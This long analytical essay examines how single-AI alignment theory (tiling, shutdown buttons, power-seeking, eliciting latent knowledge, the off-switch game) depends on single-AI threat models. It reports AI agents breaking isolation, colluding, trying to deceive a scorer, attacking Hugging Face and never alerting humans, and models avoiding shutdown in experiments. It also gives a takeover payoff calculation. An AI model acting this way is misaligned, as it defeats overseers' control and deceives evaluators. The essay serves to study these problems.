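Christiano and Critch argued about this remaining part of the claim in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In Critch's Production Web story, competing automated companies use up what people need to live, and no single AI takes over. Christiano and the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy thought the story showed ordinary misalignment. In their view, the companies' AI systems were failing to serve their owners, so a solution for one AI would have prevented the disaster.

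Christiano asked why a company would aim to maximise production if its AI was aligned with its shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would automate, trade and invest as fast as its competitors, but would still spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as the machines in Critch's story work to secure electricity. If the AI running the company saw disaster coming, it could warn the board. He wanted Critch to identify a decision where an aligned company would act against its owners.

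Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive that at first checks regularly with its board. The meetings keep its decisions close to what the board wants, but they slow the company down, and rival companies are cutting their own meetings. The board tells it to act without checking. When it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, the board replies, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop, but they can't reach an agreement, partly because competition law limits the agreements companies can make. Each company's AI follows its instructions, but together the companies drift towards an outcome that none of the boards wanted.

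Christiano said that an AI that keeps its owners satisfied with each decision while moving further from what they really want is misaligned, and a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He and Critch disagreed partly about what "aligned" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, so a system can be highly aligned and still drift. Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees but thought this system had very little of it. Another commenter suggested that they might disagree about how hard the checks are. A system is only slightly misaligned if a few people can correct it in two days, but badly misaligned if correcting it takes as much work as training it did.

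They also disagreed about how much it costs a company to keep serving people. Christiano thought the cost was small. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income while others save 99% would lose about half their share of the world by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction saved, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his argument. Five per cent of an economy that large would support everyone alive many times over.

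Critch agreed that the long-run loss is tiny, but he worried about the early part of a takeoff, when a small advantage might decide who sets the rules. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a group that cares only about efficiency grows too gradually to alarm anyone. Its productivity helps its host culture threaten the other, which responds by allowing a similar group to grow. The two groups then cooperate with each other better than their host cultures do. Christiano asked for a concrete case, arguing that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose to one that sold them, and that selling them would also benefit America. Critch didn't supply one but said he would write a separate post about the confusion.

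Others in the discussion took the transfer claim further. Kosoy argued that people with aligned AIs could ask them to design AIs that cooperate, and that an uncooperative AI has a reason to make itself cooperative if it thinks there is even a small chance that others will do the same. She found it plausible that cooperation reduces to aligning each AI with its user, though she called for more research. The researcher Carl Shulman argued that honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of the few most powerful countries that they too were about to die. He said those governments could force a slowdown and had avoided nuclear war so far. He thought aligning each AI reasonably well with its user would remove most of the risk, unless small firms or countries could match the great powers before anyone stopped them.

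In one reply's version of Critch's story about two countries with automatic retaliation, both countries' AIs sincerely try to help. They are good at most things but bad at bargaining, and they wrongly convince their leaders that the threat of retaliation will keep the peace. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over control to systems that couldn't forecast such a disaster. The case still shows how a solution for one AI could fail for many, because an AI that is trying to do what its user wants may lack the skill to deal with other AIs.

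Christiano and Critch ended closer to agreement than they began. Critch wrote that the problem is a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that solving it takes skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano thought they broadly agreed on that, but they still differed about what new researchers should work on. Christiano thought aligning one AI with one user was the easiest way to make progress, and he doubted the value of most of the technical work on cooperation that Critch recommended. Critch expected technology companies to work hard on alignment anyway, so he would steer newcomers towards systems with many users and many AIs, without asking people like Christiano to switch. They also still disagreed about how alignment affects the speed of deployment, which depended partly on company plans they couldn't discuss in public.

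How well a solution for one AI would work for many depends on what the solution includes. If an aligned AI understands its owner's long-term interests, warns the owner when competition threatens them, and stays reliable without supervision, the solution would solve much of the problem in a world with many AIs. If the AI only follows instructions and keeps its owner content, it wouldn't. But if defenders of the claim expand the definition of a solution each time someone describes a disaster, the claim becomes true by definition and wouldn't help researchers decide what to work on. Even the stronger version covers only owners, so passengers who overpay for a ferry would have no AI acting for them.

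### A guarantee for one system among a thousand

In the same discussion, Critch warned against treating an almost perfectly aligned system as if it were perfect. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, whereas doing the same with one still gives one.

Suppose a theorist produces a guarantee that a system has at most a 0.1% chance of causing irreversible harm in any year. If n systems each have a chance p and fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is

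1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1,000 AI systems each have an independent 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails that year is about 63%. To bring that chance back to 0.1%, each system's yearly risk would have to be about one in a million, a thousand times lower.

If the systems are identical copies that fail only under the same conditions, the chance of any failure returns to 0.1%, but a failure would affect all 1,000 copies at once. Real systems would probably be in between. The third row of the table is for the case where nine-tenths of each system's risk comes from a cause shared by all the systems, and the rest is specific to that system.

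| Systems | Chance of at least one failure in a year | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | The only system fails |
| 1,000 independent | 63% | Usually one or two fail |
| 1,000 with mostly shared causes | about 10% | Usually one fails, but all fail together about once in 1,100 years |
| 1,000 identical copies | 0.1% | All 1,000 fail |

The last three rows all average one failed system per year, but they differ in how the failures are spread out. When one system in a thousand fails, the other 999 may be able to limit the damage, unless the harm is already irreversible, as the guarantee assumes, whereas no working system is left to help when all of them fail together. A safety case for many AIs therefore needs to estimate how much of the risk they share, which a theorem about one AI doesn't provide.

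The calculation also assumes that a 0.1% risk measured for one system alone still holds when other systems bargain with it, copy it or pass it new tools. And it counts only failures of individual systems. In Critch's example, each system does what its board tells it to, so the calculation would leave out the risk he describes even with a perfect score in every row.

### Do copies of one model count as one agent?

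A theory of one agent might apply to a thousand copies of a model if the copies are one agent. An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence on whether they are. OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking exercises and meant to isolate them from one another. Many of them found a way to exchange messages, and a large group went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI invited three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main channel, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model. OpenAI had launched tens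 of thousands of agents, so most were not part of this group. The investigators couldn't say how the behaviour arose in training, because that was outside their agreed scope.

Some of the behaviour looks like that of a single agent. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own exercises, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. New arrivals quickly understood messages that seem too short for an outsider to understand, perhaps because the copies think alike. One agent with a large budget assigned work to others, who passed work on in turn. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to that agent. Several agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, so that the others would learn something.

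Many agents having the same interest could also explain these facts. Many of the exercises were accidentally impossible to solve. Agents given one of these wanted to fool the automatic scorer, and a trick that worked for one would work for all. The investigators had AI analysts classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. The analysts labeled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 as mentioning helping their peers or the group. The investigators didn't check these labels closely. Agents often gave several reasons, but self-interest alone could explain most of the joining.

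The sacrifices were often small, too. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their budget left, and many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves. Agents with more to lose hesitated. One with a very large budget left worried about giving up its own chance, and others urged it to go ahead. Another promised to run a risky experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours until a third reminded it of its promise.

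The agents also behaved like separate parties who couldn't fully trust one another. Agents announced holds on shared equipment that others ignored. One proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing messages cryptographically to prove who sent them. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, and the agent that proposed it complied.

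*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay that one of the investigators published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot". A reader suggested a simpler explanation than group loyalty, which is that an AI trying very hard to complete its task may find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence the evaluator. Giving copies of one model conflicting goals could separate the two explanations. If the copies still made sacrifices for one another, that would be strong evidence of a common purpose. The July incident didn't test this because a good trick helped all the AIs involved. It also doesn't show how copies would behave if they belonged to rival companies.

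The incident gives clearer evidence that copies can fail together. From the paper describing the exercises, the agents wrongly concluded that the scorer would read their records to check how they had got each answer. They had found a way to produce correct answers within hours, and according to the investigators they could have passed by submitting them. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive a check that OpenAI wasn't running. Having more agents didn't correct the mistake, because they were all reasoning from the same source.

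The agents didn't act as a check on one another either. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so. For a safety plan that relies on AIs to report other AIs, this failure matters more than whether the group counts as one agent, because copies that never communicated could share it.

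The investigation had a similar weakness. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. About 5% of the attackers were copies of the same model. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions was lost. A reader of the *Brief independent investigation* called the terms of access "extremely restrictive" and wanted a neutral body with full access and editorial independence. The report's message counts are fairly reliable, more so than its account of motives.

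### Theory that needs no scenario

A theorist can also give up the transfer claim and argue that basic theory needs no threat model. In 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, described the aim of its research as "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity. Good mathematicians around 1700 were confused about what happens when you add eight to infinity, but students today aren't, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. Soares hoped for similar progress on ideas such as optimisation and goals.

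This defence works well for logical uncertainty, since that problem arises in every scenario. It also avoids the difficulty about the hardest case, because clearer concepts don't have to solve any problem completely.

Some critics doubt that the concepts exist. In his 2018 essay *Realism about Rationality*, Richard Ngo questioned the assumption that intelligence has a simple and powerful theory, as motion does in physics. If intelligence is more like a messy collection of skills, a theorist could work for decades on an elegant idealisation that describes no real system. Progress is also hard to measure, because a theorist who feels less confused may only have become used to a set of definitions. Christiano can at least say what would count against one of his methods. MIRI also decided in 2018 to keep much of its new work private, which made that work harder for outsiders to judge.

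Deconfusion does not entirely remove the scenario's influence either, because theorists have to choose which confusion to clear up first. Someone who expects one self-improving machine will want to understand how an agent can trust its successor, while someone who expects thousands of AIs may be more puzzled by what it means for a group of copies to want something, or which of them is responsible for a joint decision. Both are basic questions, and a good answer to either would be useful in several futures. But if most theorists choose from a list written with one machine in mind, they will largely neglect the second kind of question.

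## What well-known theory problems take for granted

A theorem can depend on the single-AI scenario in three ways. It may be false without one of the scenario's assumptions, because a step in the proof uses it. It may stay true but matter less, because the danger it describes becomes easier to survive. Or only the paper's introduction may rely on the scenario, so the rest would stand without it. Each assumption has to be checked separately, because the same theorem can need a single AI for its proof, matter because there is only one chance to get alignment right, and not depend on takeoff speed at all.

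### An agent that trusts its successors

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff gave the best-known formal treatment of how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. Their agent acts only when it can prove, in a fixed formal system T, that the action will achieve its goal. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule. If each generation approves the next, the design repeats like tiles on a floor, so they called these "tiling agents".

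The parent then meets the obstacle described in the 2014 agenda, since it can't trust a successor that uses the same formal system, T. To rely on the successor's proofs, the parent needs the step "if T proves this, it is true". Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, blocks that step, because T can prove "if T proves X, then X" only when it can already prove X. The parent can therefore approve only actions whose success it has already proved itself, which makes a smarter successor pointless.

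An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker system. A strong system can prove a weaker one sound, so an agent using system 5 can build a successor that uses system 4. That successor must give its own successor system 3, and the agents soon run out of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found cleverer ways around the obstacle but thought they had only partly solved the underlying puzzle.

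The scenario is part of the reason for demanding proof. Yudkowsky wanted proof because small risks add up over many self-modifications. If each of 200 rewrites has an independent 1% chance of corrupting the AI's goals, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If people outside can catch and undo nine in ten of the bad rewrites, that chance drops to 18%, which makes proof less important.

Abram Demski, who has worked on tiling for years, has since dropped the proof-based approach. In *seeking collaborators*, a call for students to join him through the AI Safety Camp mentoring programme, he wrote that he knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still pursuing tiling. When a commenter asked how much the Löbian obstacle mattered, he answered that probability-based results seemed strong enough and needed solutions that looked less suspicious.

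Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) proved some results of that kind in *Understanding Trust*. In their definition, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't change the other when given the chance. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole plan of behaviour at once. For every plan in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another that leads to the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two plans have the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

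Demski and his co-authors find this unsatisfying, since an agent that settles everything at once never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. A second theorem covers an agent that chooses one action at a time, but it assumes that the agent never falls into a certain kind of trap. Suppose an agent must twice press either a green or a red button, with no memory of the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, and get $5 instead of $10.

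Both theorems also assume what Demski and colleagues call fairness, meaning that nothing in the world rewards or punishes an agent for how it thinks. This is a mild assumption for an AI that deals only with physical objects, but other agents can violate it. For example, a supplier might read its customers' code and give a $100 discount to any buyer with a hard-wired ban on reselling. A buyer that would choose not to resell anyway gets no discount, so it would be $100 better off if it rewrote itself to include the ban, even though its behavior would be the same. The theorems' conclusion can therefore be false among agents that inspect one another, while the Löbian obstacle remains.

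Demski wants to extend tiling to one AI that serves people with different values, and then to many AIs with different values. *Understanding Trust* covers neither case, though it lists trust between separate agents as a possible use of tiling theorems. It also lists the questions of whether people can justifiably trust an AI and whether an AI would be content to let people change it.

### The shutdown button

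The last of those uses is corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to accept correction. Soares and colleagues introduced the term in a 2015 paper that set five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when the button is pressed, not prevent the press, not cause it, make any new agents it builds corrigible too, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes the set-up as a search for one utility function U that combines a normal function, U_N, with a shutdown function, U_S. Switching from U_N to U_S when the button is pressed fails. Suppose a warehouse AI expects a utility of 100 from normal work and 0 from shutdown, and there is a 20% chance that someone will press the button. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 80. Disabling it lowers utility by 1 but guarantees normal work, for a total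 of 99, so the AI disables it. The standard fix, utility indifference, gives the AI 100 whenever it shuts down. Leaving the button alone is then worth 100 whether or not someone presses it, so the AI has no reason to give up any utility to disable it.

But the compensating reward doesn't make the AI care about the button. Suppose it builds helper robots and scores 100 if it gives them shutdown circuits, or 102 if it uses those parts for something else. It will leave the circuits out. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes this failure for a simple version of the scheme. (CIRL models an AI that learns a person's goals while helping them.) *Human Control* (2023) adds that an indifferent agent has no incentive to maintain equipment that it uses only for shutting down, or to make sure it receives the correct instruction.

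The agent's lack of interest in receiving correct instructions matters more when its owner has rivals. In the single-AI scenario, only the programmers are near the button, but in a competitive market another company might gain by pressing it. The warehouse AI scores 100 whether or not a competitor shuts it down, so it won't give up 1 point to guard the button, even though its owner loses 20 on average. The indifference theorem still holds, but the owner may no longer want an agent that satisfies it.

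According to *Human Control*, no algorithm had met all the 2015 requirements by 2023. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a construction that works for any goal and meets four of the requirements, with an extension for the one about new agents.

Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 that the trouble doesn't require a utility function. His theorem uses six conditions on an agent's preferences, including that they are transitive (if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), that it prefers higher chances of better outcomes, and that it doesn't mind the act of tampering with the button. In his set-up, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or press it. If it prefers what it expects from staying on to what it expects from shutting down, it will reliably prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button itself. Even a slight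 preference is enough, because the agent doesn't mind tampering.

Thornley's remedy is an agent with no preference between histories of different lengths. It prefers a good hour to a bad one but has no preference between an hour and a day. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid puzzles to choose at random between a short and a long game, and to collect as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. The agents came close to the best possible score for both random choice and coin collection.

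In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects to how much reward a neutral agent gives up. Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 9. An ordinary agent plays the long game and gets 9 coins. The neutral agent plays each half the time and averages 5, yet it earns a perfect usefulness score because it did as well as possible at each length. Cullen and colleagues know that their score differs from everyday usefulness.

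Thorstad also argues that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request is evidence that something is wrong, so a sensible agent might prefer to stop once it receives one, as in a model called the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes might also mind ignoring a request, which breaks the condition about tampering. To get from the theorem to a catastrophe, he says, a theorist has to argue that the agent will care very little about people even after an emphatic warning. This narrows what the theorem shows, but his reply relies on the agent's values being roughly right, and people want a shutdown button mainly in case those values have gone wrong.

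Thorstad also describes a 2026 experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. The task had no stakes, so the experiment is weak evidence about catastrophes, but it shows that the shutdown problem arises in products people already use. The proofs in a shutdown paper would still hold if its opening paragraph described an office assistant instead of a superintelligence.

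### Power and the number of options

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain sense, most goals make it worth keeping one's options open. They used a Markov decision process with one agent and a finite number of states. They defined the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the total reward the best policy would earn starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future reward, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

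In a small example of the argument, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state permanently, or enter a room with three states and settle in any of them. The four states have rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. If the agent cares about the distant future, it goes to the state with reward 4. That state is shutdown in 6 of the 24 possible orders and is in the room in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards give the first state more power than the second as give it less.

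The model assumes an extreme form of unity, with only one agent. It doesn't specify the agent's design beyond a reward function that the agent pursues perfectly. It includes no takeoff, lead or single chance. Turner and colleagues then add the frightening conclusion as a conjecture, that far-sighted agents tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". The theorem can't establish this, because the model has no other agents. Trivedi and colleagues would call the model a case of singleton framing.

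In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad criticizes the method of counting states. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with a group of ten connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Ten of the 13 states that could have the highest reward are now in this group, so by the same reasoning as before, 77% of the possible reward orderings lead the agent to stay there permanently. A defender can answer that any sensible agent would value the ten states equally. But then the number of states no longer predicts what an agent will do, and the original argument loses its support too.

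Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár tried to connect the result to training in 2023. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. For each such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, there is another that swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, this second function favours staying on. When there are many such states, only a small minority of the functions favour shutdown.

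This conclusion is false if training makes some of those functions much more likely than others, and Thorstad thinks it does. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake won't steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. Language models do generalise in roughly this way, but that doesn't show that they will act on what they know. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

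A recent paper shows how a theorem can depend on a lead. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns r in every period while people have a chance p of shutting it down. Cooperation is worth

r / (1 − γ(1 − p)),

which is about 50r if γ is 0.99 and p is 1%. Taking over costs C once and is then worth γr / (1 − γ), or 99r. A takeover therefore pays whenever it costs less than about 49r.

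Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that nobody can threaten the AI afterwards, which amounts to giving it a decisive strategic advantage. If rivals had a 1% chance per period of shutting it down afterwards, even a costless takeover would be worth slightly less than cooperation. If a takeover cost 10r and failure meant shutdown, the AI would need a 61% chance of success to prefer it to cooperation. Saklakov discusses the case of several AIs only in words and leaves the theorems to later work.

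A few researchers have included other players in the definition of power. Jacob Stavrianos and Turner did so in 2021 for games in which one player's gain is another's loss, and found that when everyone plays well, one player can gain power only at the expense of others. This result is closer to the original worry about resources, but it depends on the players' interests being opposed.

### Finding out what the AI knows

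In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Its standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI is a predictor, a network that learns to forecast what the cameras will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the predictor's internal numbers may reflect the theft even though the video looks normal. ARC asked how to train a second network, the reporter, to use those numbers to answer truthfully whether the diamond is still there.

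People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates the information the predictor holds, while the other gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match on 10,000 ordinary nights, but only the translator reports the theft when it happens.

ARC had no theorem and judged proposals by Christiano's worst-case method. One idea was to penalise reporters that need a lot of computation. Suppose that imitating a person always takes 200 units, while translating takes 50 for a small predictor and 500 for a large one, whose concepts are further from ours. The penalty would favour the translator in small experiments and the imitator in the large system people care about. ARC ran a contest in early 2022 and gave prizes to 32 of 197 proposals, but none solved the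 problem.

Soares and Fallenstein had earlier posed a related problem, also about diamonds. Suppose someone defines a goal in terms of carbon atoms, but the AI's model of the world uses quantum physics. The AI then has to find the atoms in its model before it can pursue the goal. They called this problem ontology identification and did not say how the AI was built. ARC instead assumes that people train a neural network, so eliciting latent knowledge drops the design assumption.

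The problem in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't depend on a fast takeoff or on one AI having a lead. The assumption of a single try comes from ARC's insistence on a method that can't fail. If the owner opens the vault the next morning and finds the diamond gone, trainers can add that night to their data, and a reporter that only says what a human would believe starts to score worse. Trainers can't do this for thefts that nobody ever discovers, so more tries make the problem smaller but don't eliminate it. With many owners, a truthful reporter would tell each of them what their own AI knows and nothing about anyone else's.

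### Values, side effects and mild optimisation

Some theorists have tried to work out how an AI could learn a complete account of human values, good enough for it to run the world without further instructions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that observing what people do isn't enough. Someone who orders tea may want tea and choose well, or want coffee and choose as badly as possible. The order fits both explanations, so the observer has to assume something about how people make mistakes. The theorem holds in any scenario, but the need for a complete account comes from imagining one AI that settles the future. An assistant that is one of many can ask its user about the task at hand, so the theorem matters less in that case.

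Work on side effects tries to limit how much an agent changes the world beyond its task, often by comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Such a limit can guarantee that the world stays roughly as it was only if there is a single AI, because the effects of many AIs can add up. If 500 farms each run an AI that may lower the water table by one centimetre, together they can lower it by five metres. The comparison can also hide the damage, because each AI can correctly calculate that its own effect was zero if a rival's pump would have taken the same water anyway.

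Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, an agent that optimises only mildly. It ranks the actions a typical person might take by how well they serve the goal, then picks at random from, say, the top 1%. It takes each action at most 100 times as often as the typical person would, so its expected harm is at most 100 times as great. If the person would cause a disaster once in a million actions, the quantilizer would cause one at most once in 10,000.

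The bound doesn't depend on how many AIs exist, but it applies to only a single choice. Over 5,000 independent choices, the chance of a disaster could reach 39%. Competition would also reward companies whose systems pick from the top 0.01%, which allows 100 times as much harm. In *seeking collaborators*, Demski calls this kind of mild optimisation "a critical safety tool" and hopes to find versions that tile.

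### Problems that start with several agents

Other problems involve several agents by definition. Critch's work on program equilibrium concerns two programs that play a prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. Each searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. In 2019 Critch proved that both programs cooperate if the limit is high enough, even though one might expect each to wait for the other and both to betray. Earlier researchers had shown the same for programs with unlimited time.

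Löb's theorem, which causes trouble for tiling agents, explains this cooperation. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. The programs can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem, cooperation is provable too. The rule also protects a program from cheats, since no sound proof can show that a cheat will cooperate.

A more trusting rule leads to a worse result. In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described programs that cooperate unless they find a proof that the other program will betray them. Two of these programs betray each other when paired. The argument is the same, with betrayal in place of cooperation.

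These theorems need at least two agents, and each must know that the code it reads is the code the other runs. A company that keeps its model secret doesn't meet that condition, and so far nobody can prove much about what a large neural network will do. Demski hopes Payor's Lemma, a newer relative of Löb's theorem, will make this kind of cooperation more robust. He also warns that standard game theory allows almost any outcome to be stable, including ones nobody wants.

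Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with large-scale conflict and suffering, deals with agents that can't trust one another's promises. Suppose two AIs dispute resources worth 100, and a fight would destroy 20. A has a 60% chance of winning today, so a fight is worth 48 to A and 32 to B, and an even split is better for both. But B is improving quickly, and next month A's chance will be 30%. A fight would then be worth only 24 to A, so B would have no reason to offer more. Because nothing binds B to a promise to keep the even split, A attacks now.

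Speed makes this worse. If A's chance were going to drop only to 57%, a fight next month would be worth 45.6 to A, and B could prevent a fight by handing over 2.4 now. With the larger drop, B would have to hand over 24, which it may not have yet. The ability to make binding promises would solve this problem, but if each AI used it to commit in advance to demanding 70 of the 100, they would still fight.

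Both problems assume agents that can hurt or help one another. If one AI has a decisive strategic advantage, it has no need to bargain, so the results don't apply. A student who takes up program equilibrium because it sounds more realistic is therefore also accepting a default assumption, that no AI gains such an advantage.

| Problem | What it assumes | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Löb's obstacle to trusting a successor | One try, as the reason for demanding proof | Holds, but matters less if people can undo mistakes |
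| Self-trust theorems (Demski and colleagues) | Unity, in that no other agent reacts to the code itself | Can be false among agents that read code |
| Shutdown button | Unity in the proofs; speed and lead in many introductions | Only the introduction relies on speed and lead |
| Turner's power theorem | Unity and unspecified design | Holds, but harm to others is a conjecture outside the proof |
| Krakovna and Kramár's training result | Unity; every reward function that fits training is equally likely | False if training favours some functions |
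| Takeover threshold (Saklakov) | Unity and a decisive lead | False if rivals remain a threat |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | One model and its trainers; one try, as the reason for a worst-case method | Remains a problem, but matters less with more tries |
| Learning complete human values | Unity and lead, as the reason for wanting a complete account | Holds, but matters less for an assistant that can ask |
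| Limits on side effects | Unity | Guarantee about the world is false for a group |
| Quantilizers | One choice at a time | Holds, but the protection weakens with repeated use |
| Program equilibrium | Several agents with readable code | Does not apply to a single AI |
| Commitment problems | Several agents, none with a decisive lead | Does not apply once one has won |

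## How a junior researcher can find the threat model in a problem

Most problem statements don't list their assumptions, so a researcher working on one has to write the list. The researcher can find the assumptions by asking six questions about the wording, then use three tests to see how much each one matters. The questions take an afternoon. The tests take longer because they involve rewriting the problem and reworking parts of the argument.

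### Six questions for the problem statement

- How many AIs act? Phrases like "the agent" usually mean one, and so does a single utility function.
- Who owns them? Someone sets the goal, someone can switch the system off, and someone bears the loss if it goes wrong. Statements often merge all three into "the human" or "the programmers".
- Who else responds? If everything outside the AI follows fixed probabilities, nobody does.
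- What happens after a failure? The model may simply end there. A demand for a method that never fails suggests that people couldn't correct a mistake.
- What came before this system? Words like "first" and "initial" suggest that people have had no practice on weaker versions.
- How was it built? Someone may have written its goal in, or trained it on examples, or the statement may give it no origin at all.

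It helps to answer questions about the threat model in the words of the problem statement, writing "unstated" where it gives no answer. The researcher then answers the same questions based on what they expect to happen in the world. Where the two sets of answers differ, the problem contains an assumption the researcher doesn't believe, though they may still want to keep it.

### The off-switch game

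*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a problem small enough to examine completely. A robot is considering an action that has some value U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it and aims to get the person as much value as possible. The robot can act without asking, ask the person, who then approves the action or switches the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

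Suppose an AI that manages a family's savings thinks an investment is worth +10 to them with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Investing without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the AI asks first, the family approves a good investment and blocks a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The AI therefore has no reason to disable its off switch.

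Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version. If the person always judges correctly, asking beats the best alternative by

min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }.

The left-hand term is the value of the good cases, which the robot would give up by switching itself off. The right-hand term is the harm in the bad cases, which it would risk by acting at once. In the example they are 6 and 4, so asking is better by 4, the smaller of the two. This advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

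The six answers are short. One AI acts, and it serves one person, who also holds the switch and bears any loss. Nobody else responds. The game ends after one decision, so nothing follows a failure, and the only history is the robot's starting probabilities. The game leaves out how the robot was built, apart from its uncertain goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They called the game an abstract model and suggested that its players could, at the extreme, stand for "the human race and the sum total of all AI systems". That reading adds the assumption that all the world's AI systems would act as one.

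### Substitution: many copies and several owners

A researcher can test a problem by replacing "the AI" with "thousands of copies run by three companies over five years" and looking for what stops making sense. In the off-switch game, "the person" no longer makes sense as a single party, because a bank might hold the switch while its customers bear the loss. The value U of an action is also no longer fixed, because it can depend on how many AIs take that action. One AI that buys a stock may get a bargain, but if a thousand AIs buy the same stock, they push up the price and the last buyers overpay.

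Questions from many copies of an AI also take up a lot of human time. If 1,000 copies each ask ten questions a day and each answer takes a minute, answering them is full-time work for about 21 people. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats the shortage of human attention as the main problem. Its model penalizes each period that a task stays unfinished, each search the AI runs, each question that interrupts the person, and the time the person takes to answer.

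Five years is also long enough for the person to change. Trivedi and colleagues describe radiologists who work with an AI that marks up scans. Junior doctors learn to spot what the AI marks, senior doctors lose practice, and both start to miss the errors the AI misses. The AI then learns from their confirmations. If this happened to the family with the savings, the family's approval would gradually stop being a check on the AI.

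The calculation still works for one copy that asks one family about something nobody else affects, such as the colour of the kitchen. Substituting a different scenario changes several things at once, so it shows where a problem might depend on its scenario but not which assumption is responsible.

### Removal: one assumption at a time

To find out how a theorem depends on its scenario, the researcher replaces each assumption separately with a plausible alternative and repeats the calculation. The conclusion may become false, stay true but matter less, or not change at all. The savings example gives all three results.

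| Assumption | Replacement | Asking | Acting at once | Conclusion that the AI will ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
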